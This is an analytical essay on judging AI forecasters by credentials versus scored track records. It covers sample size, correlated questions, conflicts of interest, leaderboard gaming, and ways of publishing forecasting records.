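These figures imply a small starting edge. If a credential correlates at 0.15 with skill, and skill varies by 0.03, someone whose credential is two standard deviations above average has an expected edge of 2 × 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.009 over an average participant. The prizewinner's 0.01 was about right, or a little generous. The true correlations are probably somewhat higher, because luck in the accuracy scores hides part of any real relationship.

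A credential may be worth even less for predicting AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions of AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from other people's. If both groups predict much the same dates, neither can turn out to be much more accurate.

Some tests give a better starting estimate of skill than a degree does. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, scores on a test of whether people's probabilities are logically consistent had a correlation with accuracy of 0.39 for the short version and 0.50 for the long one. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. If a test explained that much of the variance in true skill, only a quarter would be left unexplained, so *k* in the example would rise from 25 to 100 and the test would deserve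 more weight than a record of 40 questions. A prizewinning AI scientist who wants people to trust their forecasts could take such a test.

### Checking the assumptions against real records

Researchers can test the rule by having each person answer two equally long sets of independent questions. The correlation between people's scores on the two sets should equal *w*. Atanasov and Himmelstein report such a test on 515 members of the Good Judgment Project. With about 21 questions in each set, the correlation was 0.75, which implies that *k* is only about 7. With that value of *k*, a record of 40 questions would deserve a weight of 0.85.

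However, the researchers split each person's questions into random halves, so both halves covered the same months. Someone who worked hard that year, or whose general outlook happened to suit it, would have done well on both. A fairer test is whether this year's ranking predicts next year's. In the same tournament, rankings from successive seasons correlated at 0.37 in one comparison and 0.44 in another. If people answered about 40 questions per season, a correlation of 0.4 implies a *k* of about 60.

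The assumed *k* of 25 lies between these two estimates, so it is reasonable for geopolitical questions. The scoring method also matters. When researchers ranked prediction market traders by earnings, the correlations between seasons were only 0.25 and 0.18. A forecaster's profits from betting on AI are therefore probably weaker evidence of skill than a Brier score.

### When 40 questions count as four or five

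The calculations so far have assumed that questions are independent, but the answers to questions about AI often depend on the same overall pace of progress. In a fast year, someone who expected faster progress than the crowd did will beat it on mathematics, programming and hacking tests alike, all because of one good insight.

The effective number of questions allows for this overlap:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation]

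If the correlation between a forecaster's luck on one question and on another is 0.2, which is also an assumption, 40 questions provide as much information as about 4.5 independent ones (40 ÷ 8.8). The weight on the record then falls from 0.62 to 0.15. The unknown forecaster's expected edge drops to about 0.005, so the listener should now prefer the prizewinner.

Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of questions can't exceed five, however many are added, so the track record's weight can't exceed 0.17. Spreading the same questions over periods in which progress ran at different speeds helps much more. The table assumes that luck in one period is unrelated to luck in the next.

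| How the 40 questions are spread | Effective number | Weight on the record |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 4.5 | 0.15 |
| Two periods of 20 questions | 8.3 | 0.25 |
| Four periods of 10 questions | 14.3 | 0.36 |
| All independent | 40 | 0.62 |

A forecaster who did moderately well both before and after the speed-up of 2024 may deserve more trust than one who did brilliantly in 2025 alone. A record that covers several subjects may also deserve more trust, because chip exports, company revenue and test scores share some causes, but not as many as two mathematics tests do.

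The formula gives too little credit to a forecaster who succeeded through a sound analysis that may work again, such as an analysis of computing power. Until progress slows, a listener can tell that forecaster from someone who always says "soon" only by examining each person's reasons.

### From geopolitics to AI

A listener often wants to know about skill on a different subject from the one in the record. The rule then needs another factor, *t*, the correlation between true skill on the old subject and on the new one. If skill varies equally on both,

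expected edge on the new subject = edge expected there from the credential + *t* × *w* × (observed edge − edge expected from the credential on the old subject)

If *t* is 0.5, the unknown forecaster's edge of 0.018 from independent questions shrinks to 0.009. That is about the same as the prizewinner's edge, provided the prize counts for as much on the new subject.

The best available evidence on *t* comes from Tetlock's study of political experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation between experts' scores inside and outside their specialties was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. The correlation between true skill levels is probably higher, since luck affects both scores. But both sets of questions were about politics and economics, so they were more alike than questions about elections and language models are.

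Superforecasters' results on AI suggest that some forecasting habits carry over to the subject better than others. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and in small steps, which should help on any subject where news arrives steadily. They also compared the event with similar past events more often than less accurate forecasters did. This could mislead them about AI, because most earlier technologies spread slowly.

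Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh forecasting skill against knowledge of AI in predicting when AGI will arrive. A track record in geopolitics is good evidence that a forecaster uses probabilities carefully, but weak evidence that the forecaster is right about how fast AI will improve.

### From AI's abilities to politics

On 1 December 2026, Nardo argued that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations when the future of AI depended mostly on technology. They did well by taking trend lines seriously even when the projections sounded like science fiction. The course of AI now depends increasingly on questions that forecasters can't answer with trend lines: whether the United States and China negotiate, how voters react to lost jobs, and who influences President Trump's views on AI.

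Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024 and on chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves. It wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks, including a Christian one. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

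This evidence comes from two scenarios involving the same forecaster, and Nardo sorted the claims by hand. The political claims may also have been harder, since forecasts of dramatic change usually fail, whatever the subject. "The internet will split up" predicts a break with a trend, while "AI will keep improving" extends one. A fairer comparison would score the same people on technical and political questions that the crowd found equally uncertain.

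Nardo's explanation is still plausible, and it matches the difference that Tetlock and colleagues found between nuclear weapons and borders. Someone with an excellent record on AI benchmarks should keep much of that credit when forecasting next year's benchmarks, but a low *t* is safer for a forecast about Congress. The listener might do better to ask a political forecaster what Congress would do if the technical forecast came true.

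### From one year to decades

Scored forecasts that look more than about a year ahead are rare, as *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes. Old long-range forecasts don't make up for this shortage very well. Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to grade, and that the information needed to grade others was secret or no longer existed.

Among Tetlock's political experts, the correlation between short-term and longer-term scores was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Most of those questions were about events no more than five years away, so they can't show whether skill lasts for decades.

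The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997 extend further into the future, to five, ten and 25 years. The average Brier score worsened by 0.002 for each extra year on nuclear weapons and by 0.005 on borders. The researchers projected those curves forward and estimated that after roughly 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than saying 50% every time. Nuclear specialists' forecasts would still be better than that after 100 years. These projections rest on only three distances, and the whole study had 47 participants.

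The study also shows that a long quiet period can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. Other participants said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

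A track record on rare disasters is very slow to show which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. Each year without one favours the first by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04 to one. After ten such years the odds are still only 1.5 to one. Even if the record did show who was better in the short run, it might not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The nuclear specialists and the others gave almost the same probabilities of nuclear war within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 (40% and 42%). The tournament on existential risks found no useful link between short-run accuracy and people's views on long-run danger.

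A listener can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent without waiting for the outcome. If the yearly chance of an event is steady at *f*, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A forecaster who gives AGI a steady 10% chance each year should therefore give it about a 65% chance within ten years, and an answer of 20% for the decade would contradict the yearly figure. In the 1997 study, the specialists who forecast nuclear proliferation best also came closest to this formula. The chance of AGI may well change from year to year, but then the forecaster should be able to say when it rises or falls.

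A second shortcut scores people by how close their forecasts are to the consensus, so it doesn't require known outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study of 175 forecasters in which closeness to the consensus on one set of questions had a correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on another. This method is risky for AI because it would have marked down the people who correctly expected fast progress on benchmarks when most forecasters did not.

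### The case for credentials

The best argument for credentials is that some experts understand causes, and a record on other questions can't reveal that. Tetlock and colleagues quote a specialist who wrote in 1997 that many countries could build a nuclear bomb but that strong forces held most of them back. The specialist's exceptions were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

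That kind of knowledge gave nuclear specialists as a group a better Brier score than generalists (0.034 against 0.057), so a credential in that field corresponded to an advantage of 0.023. On the same assumptions as before, someone without the credential would have needed an observed advantage of about 0.037 across 40 independent questions to match it. On borders, the specialists did slightly worse than the generalists (0.097 against 0.092), so the credential didn't indicate better forecasts.

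One reply to the argument from causes is that the listener learned all this from scores. A credential earns a high starting value when its holders have done well on similar questions. Specialists' better results on benchmarks justify a modest starting edge for their technical AI forecasts, but there is no comparable evidence for their forecasts of AGI, jobs or politics. Causal knowledge is also easier to share than a degree. The nuclear researchers suggest that four questions, including whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it fears for its survival, might reproduce much of the specialists' judgment, so an outsider who learns to ask the right questions may not need a credential.

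Inside information is a separate advantage. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies hold the most informative evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code. An outsider with an excellent track record may not have seen any of it. This justifies giving more weight to an insider's forecasts about the next model or the next year, especially if the insider gives specific facts that others can check later.

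A job title is a rough guide to what someone has seen. That information soon goes out of date, and employees lose access when they leave. Access also affects track records. If a forecaster earned good scores while reading a company's internal results, those scores are weaker evidence of how well the person will do without that access.

Defenders of credentials can also point out that a track record covers only the past, and AI may soon enter a situation with no precedent. If AI systems take over most AI research, trends that held for years could change sharply. A forecaster who succeeded by extending those trends would then fail, while a scientist who understands how the systems work might anticipate the change.

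New situations are a problem for credentials too. A prize from 2018 rewards understanding of the technology as it was then, and the people who know today's systems best disagree about whether current methods can reach AGI at all. When conditions change, a careful listener should trust the record less without automatically trusting the credential more. It is safer to consider a wider range of dates and average several people's forecasts. Listeners can also check how forecasters did after earlier surprises, and who adjusted quickly, by looking at the year after ChatGPT appeared or the period after progress sped up in 2024.

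### How far to discount for a financial interest

No study seems to have measured how much a financial interest should count against a forecaster with a good record. If the scored forecasts were public, covered the same kind of question, and were made while the forecaster had the same stake, the scores already include any harm the interest did. Under the weighting rule, discounting the forecaster again for the interest would count that harm twice. If a chief executive's predicted dates have tended to be too early by a consistent factor, a listener can still use the next forecast by multiplying the predicted wait by that factor.

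A good Brier score doesn't rule out moderate exaggeration. Adding ten percentage points to every probability worsens a perfectly informed forecaster's expected score by only 0.1² = 0.01. MacKay calculates that a forecaster with errors of that size has a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

Comparing the average stated probability with how often the events happened is a more sensitive test. Luck typically moves the gap between them by at most 0.5 ÷ √*n*, so about 96 independent questions are enough to reveal a consistent ten-point bias, and 40 are enough to reveal one of about 15 points. With the equivalent of only 4.5 independent questions, a bias would have to reach 46 points to be detectable. Even a good record on AI therefore can't show that a company leader doesn't exaggerate.

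Having a stake in a subject doesn't prove that someone exaggerates, either. Nuclear specialists overstated the spread of nuclear weapons less than generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to overstate it because that would make their field look more important. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring a bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists answered anonymously, however, so they had nothing to gain by sounding alarmed. An AI executive's anonymous survey answer may likewise deserve more trust than the same person's remarks to investors.

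A track record should be discounted more when the new forecast affects the forecaster's income more than the questions in the record did. Someone may forecast test scores honestly for years and still skew a prediction about whether their own product will be safe or how much it will earn.

The weight a credential deserves should also depend on whether the forecast serves the forecaster's interests. Suppose a chief executive would publicly predict AGI within three years 90% of the time if the company's private evidence supported it, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Hearing the prediction should multiply a listener's odds that the evidence supports it by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). If the executive declines to make the prediction, the odds that the evidence doesn't support it should rise fourfold (0.4 ÷ 0.1). The same applies to sceptics. A scientist who is building an alternative to today's language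 models has something to gain from predicting that those models will stall, so the opposite prediction from that scientist would be especially informative.

Some forecasters with a stake in the outcomes they are scored on can also influence those outcomes. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The public learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. A company leader who correctly predicts a score on such a test may have shown foresight, or just control over the result. When judging people with that influence, a listener should count only the questions whose outcomes an independent body measured on the product customers received.

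## How can a track record be kept so that it is hard to game?

A track record is hardest to game when people other than the forecaster choose the questions, write the criteria and judge the answers, and when several forecasters answer the same questions on the same day. Forecasters who control any of these can improve their scores without forecasting better, often unintentionally. The best-known public lists of AI predictions fall well short of this standard.

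### Easy questions and skipped questions

Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions. A forecaster who says 2% about fifty things that never happen gets a score of 0.02², or 0.0004. Someone who takes on fifty questions as uncertain as coin flips can't expect better than 0.25, even by knowing every probability exactly. The gap is due to the questions and is no evidence of skill. On Metaculus, the crowd's average score by subject category ranges from about 0.04 to 0.45 (the 5th and 95th percentiles). If two forecasters have no questions in common, a listener can compare each of them with a crowd that answered that forecaster's questions.

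Average scores also reward forecasters for skipping uncertain questions, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. These are the questions on which listeners most need help. When forecasts are scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), lower scores are better, and even a perfectly informed forecaster has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) on a question with a true probability of *q*. Someone with an average of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, should therefore skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90% to protect that average. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will make their average worse whatever happens, because the squared gap will be more than 0.3².

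Adding up a forecaster's gains over the crowd, instead of averaging them, leaves much less reason to skip questions. But a sum also rewards answering more questions, which is easy to do by copying the crowd. If two people forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.10, while someone who copies their average of 70% gets a better score of 0.09. One researcher, himself among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought in 2021 that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the crowd's median without any thought.

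Metaculus has since changed its scoring. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that many tournament questions now hide the crowd's forecast at first. A forecaster's "peer score" is the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, and an unanswered question counts as zero. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by skipping a question just because everyone will find it hard. Skipping still protects people who expect to do worse than average, so a record should also show how many questions each person answered.

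### Early and late forecasts

Two people can answer the same question with very different information. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, for example, later respondents already knew of OpenAI's o3 announcement. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. The second ranking is fairer because it leaves out people who had that extra information.

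Questions that can resolve early cause a less obvious problem. For example, "Will AI do this by the end of 2027?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public site that recruits new superforecasters from its top 2%, handled such questions badly because it averaged scores over the time until a question resolved. If the event happened early, the first few days counted as the whole period.

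Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. Someone who says *p* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards can expect a score of

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2 ÷ 52) × *p*²

This is lowest when *p* is about 74%, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by forecasting 74%. Metaculus removes this incentive by giving everyone a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so that every day keeps its original weight.

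The flaw doesn't discredit the original superforecasters. Sempere and Lawsen's examples suggest that exploiting it might have improved scores by 10–20%, but Good Judgment reports its superforecasters were 35–72% more accurate than rival research teams.

### Vague claims and missing failures

In December 2024 the *National Law Review* published experts' predictions about AI and law in 2025. A university team split them into 141 claims and checked each one. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* says the claims had no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria, and that many were so vague that they could hardly fail.

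Someone who writes the scoring criteria after a forecast has been made can decide whether it counts as correct. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, judged this "false in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. That reading may be sensible, but Amodei had not agreed to it. Forecasters and judges should agree on the criteria in advance, and the judge should have no stake in the result.

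Lifland kept his own name off the AI Digest leaderboard because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. But his colleagues at the AI Futures Project still competed, and three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. He lists only staff who had agreed to share their names, so any who did badly could have gone unnamed.

Forecasters can make guesswork look like skill by hiding their failures. Someone who opens 32 accounts and gives each a different set of yes-or-no answers to five questions is certain to have one perfect record, and can then delete the other 31 accounts. A forecaster can also use fake accounts to make bad forecasts on the same questions, so that the real account looks better than the crowd. To prevent this, a platform can allow one account per verified person and store dated copies of every forecast that the forecaster can't delete.

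### Why contests reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if forecasters care about their scores, but not if they care only about coming first. Suppose nine people honestly say that an event is 70% likely, and a tenth believes the same. If the tenth also says 70%, all ten tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning a random draw. If the tenth says 100% instead, their expected Brier score is worse, but they win outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

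*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. In this model, they should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe, which can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision-maker who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it, but leaderboard readers rarely know this.

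An honest forecaster can even be certain to lose a competition. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses although her forecast is exactly right.

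Some people act on this incentive. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Forecasters gain less from distorting their answers in contests with more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it answered honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two answers. Distorting an answer helped much less after about ten questions. The 13.5% is hardly better than the 10% expected from luck alone, so a five-question contest provides very little evidence of who is best.

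Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case unless it picks its winner partly at random. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With *n* forecasters, each person's chance of winning on one question is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (the others' average Brier score − the person's own Brier score)

In the ten-person example, an honest forecaster still has a 10% chance of winning. One who says 100% has a 10.9% chance if the event happens and a 4.9% chance if it doesn't, or 9.1% on average, so exaggerating no longer helps. With several questions, the organisers hold a lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, provided the questions are independent and the forecasters treat them that way.

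The lottery needs many questions because, with *n* forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2/*n* chance of winning each. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions required grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They offer a method from machine learning that needs fewer questions, in which each person's chance of winning changes gradually with their score. Forecasters might still misreport their beliefs slightly, but they wouldn't gain from large exaggerations. Neither method helps much when the answers depend on one another, as they often do for AI. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster if every question is a copy of the first.

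Metaculus divides prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and gives less weight to questions closely related to others in the tournament. Squaring still rewards some risk-taking in a short contest, because someone who doubles their score gets about four times the money. Listeners should therefore look at scores before ranks, and be more cautious about titles that depend on rank, including "superforecaster".

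Contests also give people a reason to withhold their arguments. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less once they realised that sharing didn't benefit them. Without those arguments, it is harder for a listener to tell whether a forecaster analysed the question well or tends to say "soon" and got lucky.

### What 33 hits out of 69 can mean

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. By 2026 it had graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives a reason for every verdict and lets readers download the data, which is more than most public forecasters do.

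The count still can't show how well they forecast, because the predictions have no probabilities. The table gives the Brier score for three sets of probabilities they might have had in mind, counting partial hits as failures.

| Possible beliefs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for the 33 hits and 20% for the rest | 0.04 |
| 48% for every prediction | 0.25 |
| 90% for every prediction | 0.43 |

The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for its predictions because most of them concern unlikely events. Some do, such as its correct prediction that a major conference or workshop would accept an AI-written paper. Others predicted that little would change. The full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), includes hits for predicting that Nvidia's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position and that no self-driving company would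 drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo's figure was 1.45 million. The scorecard counts each of these correct predictions as one hit.

The success rate also depends on how partial hits are counted. It is 48% if they all count as misses and 67% if they all count as hits. Partial hits made up eight of the first 59 verdicts but five of the latest ten. One of those five was for a prediction that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order that put pressure on state laws, but the Court made no such ruling. A judge who applied the prediction as worded would have recorded a miss.

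The forecasters say they never edit a prediction's wording after publication. But according to their scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened an earlier prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of AI chips, changing "acquires" to "acquires or builds". They graded it a hit, citing reports that Sam Altman was raising huge sums and that big cloud companies were designing their own chips. Neither would have satisfied the narrower wording.

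One of the nine open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It has no definition of AGI, so whoever grades it next year will have to choose one first.

The forecasters conclude from the scorecard up to mid-2026 that they are better at predicting technology and its builders than at predicting dealmakers and governments. That fits Nardo's argument about AI forecasters and politics, but it is weak evidence because their low scores on geopolitics and investment rest on four predictions each, and they did better on policy than on research.

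### How the choice of claims shapes the verdict

The AI Forecast Ledger usefully saves archived copies of its sources and lists changes to each verdict. But its tally of one hit in five, which seems to reflect badly on AI forecasters, is hard to interpret once you examine individual entries.

The site credits the one hit, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It comes from a bet with Paul Christiano, who set out the predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave the medal an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky said only that the chance was more than 16%. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The one "bit" of credit that Christiano had offered Yudkowsky for a win describes the result much better than "hit" does. A bit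 is the logarithmic reward for giving an outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it.

Whether Geoffrey Hinton's prediction counts as a miss depends on the criterion used to grade it. The Ledger records his claim as deep learning outperforming radiologists within five years, but grades it by whether the demand for radiologists or the number of them fell. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice to stop training them, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than they could by 2021. Two AI models agreed with the verdict in a blind check, but their agreement is little help if the criterion doesn't measure what Hinton claimed.

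Short headings can also leave out a forecaster's doubts. The Ledger lists Elon Musk's claim as "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025". According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he had said "probably". If he meant 60%, his penalty for the miss under the Brier score is 0.36, compared with 1 for a claim of certainty.

The order in which claims settle creates a further bias. Suppose ten people predict when AI will reach some milestone. The first says within one year, the second within two, and so on up to ten, and AI reaches it after five and a half. After three years, only the three earliest predictions have settled, all as misses. Once the milestone is reached, everyone who allowed six years or more gets a hit, including the person who allowed ten. Hit counts therefore make optimists look bad at first, and never penalise the most cautious forecasters for allowing too much time. Yann LeCun's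 prediction that human-level AI is a decade away is among those still open on the Ledger.

*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it graded for 2025 had overestimated AI. It warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd and the expert panels found underestimates instead, because they asked a wider range of people about measures chosen in advance. Both findings can be correct, but only the panels' answers are good evidence of what informed people expected.

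Loose grading can make forecasters look more accurate than they are, too. AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by three researchers and uses AI to help grade them. In one, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by mid-2026. The site marked it as confirmed by adding up all the revenue of three cloud businesses, much of which is unrelated to AI.

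### Scoring scenarios through early indicators

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims and each is 90% likely, the chance that all come true is only 12% (0.9²⁰). Scoring the claims one at a time is fairer. Ideally, someone other than the author would list them at publication, and the author would give each a probability. That would avoid the choices the *AI 2027* team faced when it graded its own scenario.

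Claims about the distant future need early indicators, which are nearer events that should turn out differently depending on who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the AI Digest survey helps track an outlook like that of *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in abilities.

An indicator is useful only if people with rival views assign it different probabilities. If one side gives a result an 80% chance and the other gives it 60%, the result favours the first view by just 1.33 to one. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Lifland notes that the respondents' accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for their median date of 2030, but the accuracy of those who expected it later would support their later dates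 equally well.

Forecasters can make an indicator more informative by saying beforehand how it would change their forecasts. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies he thought a medal was about twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 than if it was not. Anyone can now check whether he revised his forecast and dispute his ratio.

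A looser approach is to score people on near-term questions and assume that the most accurate will also be right about later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no useful link between near-term accuracy and long-run views.

### Predicting what other experts will say

Forecasters can also get a score on a distant claim by predicting other people's answers to it. For example, they might predict the median AGI date that a separate panel will give next month. This works only if the panel is close to the truth and the forecasters can't influence it.

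The first assumption can fail badly. Less than two years before AI produced its solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, AI researchers' median date for a breakthrough of that kind was about 2054. A forecaster who correctly predicted that median would have had a perfect score, while one who expected the breakthrough in 2026 would have had to hide that belief to score well.

A record should keep a forecaster's own probability separate from their prediction of an expert panel's answer, because the latter measures knowledge of expert opinion. Predicting what a panel will say in 2030 is a better test than predicting what it says now, because its members will have seen more evidence by then. But this works only if the members judge that evidence well and agree on what terms like "AGI" mean.

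### A record worth trusting

A track record deserves substantial weight if it meets these conditions:

- People with no stake in the results chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, and covered several subjects.
- Every question had a deadline, written criteria and a named judge who was not competing.
- The forecasters gave probabilities for the whole set on the same dates. Anyone who skipped a question received the crowd's forecast for it, and the record shows how often that happened.
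- An outside archive holds a dated copy of every forecast, revision and change of verdict, under one verified identity per person.
- Any prizes depended on scores under a proper scoring rule, not on finishing first.
- The results show each person's score beside those of the crowd and a simple trend on the same questions, with the effective number of questions.
- Forecasters disclosed any financial interest in the outcomes and any power to influence them.

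## What would give scored track records more influence?

The proposal with the best support is to show a short track record next to the forecast. Experiments have tested something close to this on real audiences, while most other proposals are supported only by arguments. Accuracy alone is not enough to give forecasts influence, since officials seldom used the hundreds of thousands of forecasts that American and British government programmes collected.

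| Proposal | Evidence that audiences respond | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Show a short record beside the forecast | Experiments on share prices, body weights and quizzes, but none on AI | Somebody must keep the record, and a short one can mislead |
| Monitor pundits publicly | None | Expensive grading, and vaguer pundits |
| Set news rules for quoting forecasters | None | Sources may refuse |
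| Ask legislative witnesses for past forecasts | None | Committee chairs may not want the answers |
| Score prestigious people | Indirect, through citations | Famous people have little to gain |
| Quote prediction markets | None on whether they change whom people believe | Unreliable prices for distant or unlikely events |

### A short record beside the forecast

Printing a forecaster's record with the forecast saves readers from looking it up. That matters because, in the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, charging people one lottery ticket to check an adviser was nearly as bad as hiding the results. A news site or briefing paper could add a line like this, with invented figures: "On 40 AI questions that closed between 2023 and 2026, she had a Brier score of 0.17, against 0.19 for the crowd (lower is better)."

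Few readers know whether a score of 0.17 is good, so the line should also include the crowd's score. For most AI forecasters, the line today would have to read "no scored forecasts". That is useful to know, but it doesn't distinguish a scientist who has never been asked for a probability from a pundit who avoids giving one.

The line could also make people trust a record too much. Forty questions from one period of fast progress may provide no more information than four or five independent ones. Önkal and colleagues advised withholding records that don't predict future accuracy. A publisher could state the effective number of independent questions, or leave out records where that number falls below some minimum.

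A publisher can also use the track record to correct the forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts experts' probabilities for six events next to those from Metaculus and three forecasting systems. It also gives the experts' figures adjusted for pessimism. Readers benefit from what the publisher knows about the experts' bias without having to interpret a score, but they have to trust the adjustment.

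Scoring a track record requires numerical forecasts, and officials seem to want them. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) report interviews with 25 policy experts and former analysts, most of whom preferred percentages to words. When asked what "moderately likely" meant, most gave figures between 50% and 75%. US intelligence standards let "likely" mean anything from 55% to 80%, so when a "likely" event happens, the analyst's Brier score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20 (lower is better). Vague words also lose information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, which consistently made them less accurate.

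### Monitoring pundits

In his WNYC Studios interview, Tetlock argued for monitoring pundits. He said we already monitor weather forecasters and, increasingly, stock analysts, so it is reasonable to ask about the records of people who give opinions on going to war. Monitoring could work by informing audiences or making pundits more careful.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect on audiences, but a 2012 field experiment on fact-checking offers some evidence of the effect on speakers. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in nine US states, warning them of the damage a bad fact-check could do. Those legislators later received fewer negative ratings, although such ratings were rare anyway. Pundits could avoid bad grades more easily by no longer making claims that can be graded.

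Loyal followers may also protect a pundit from the effects of a bad score. Tetlock said that hedgehogs usually belong to a movement whose members help them explain failures away, for instance by saying that the event will still happen soon or that the forecast was "the right mistake to have made". AI forecasters who expect imminent AGI and those who expect a crash both have such supporters.

Grading predictions by hand is slow. Five Hamilton College students checked the predictions of 26 pundits and could not distinguish the accuracy of 16 pundits from a coin flip. A faster method would be to invite pundits to give probabilities on the same set of questions and to publish the names of those who decline.

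Newsrooms could require any story that quotes a forecast with a deadline to give the forecaster's probability, what would count as a correct forecast, and how the person's earlier forecasts on the subject turned out. A story about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings would then mention his 2016 forecast about radiologists as well as his Nobel Prize.

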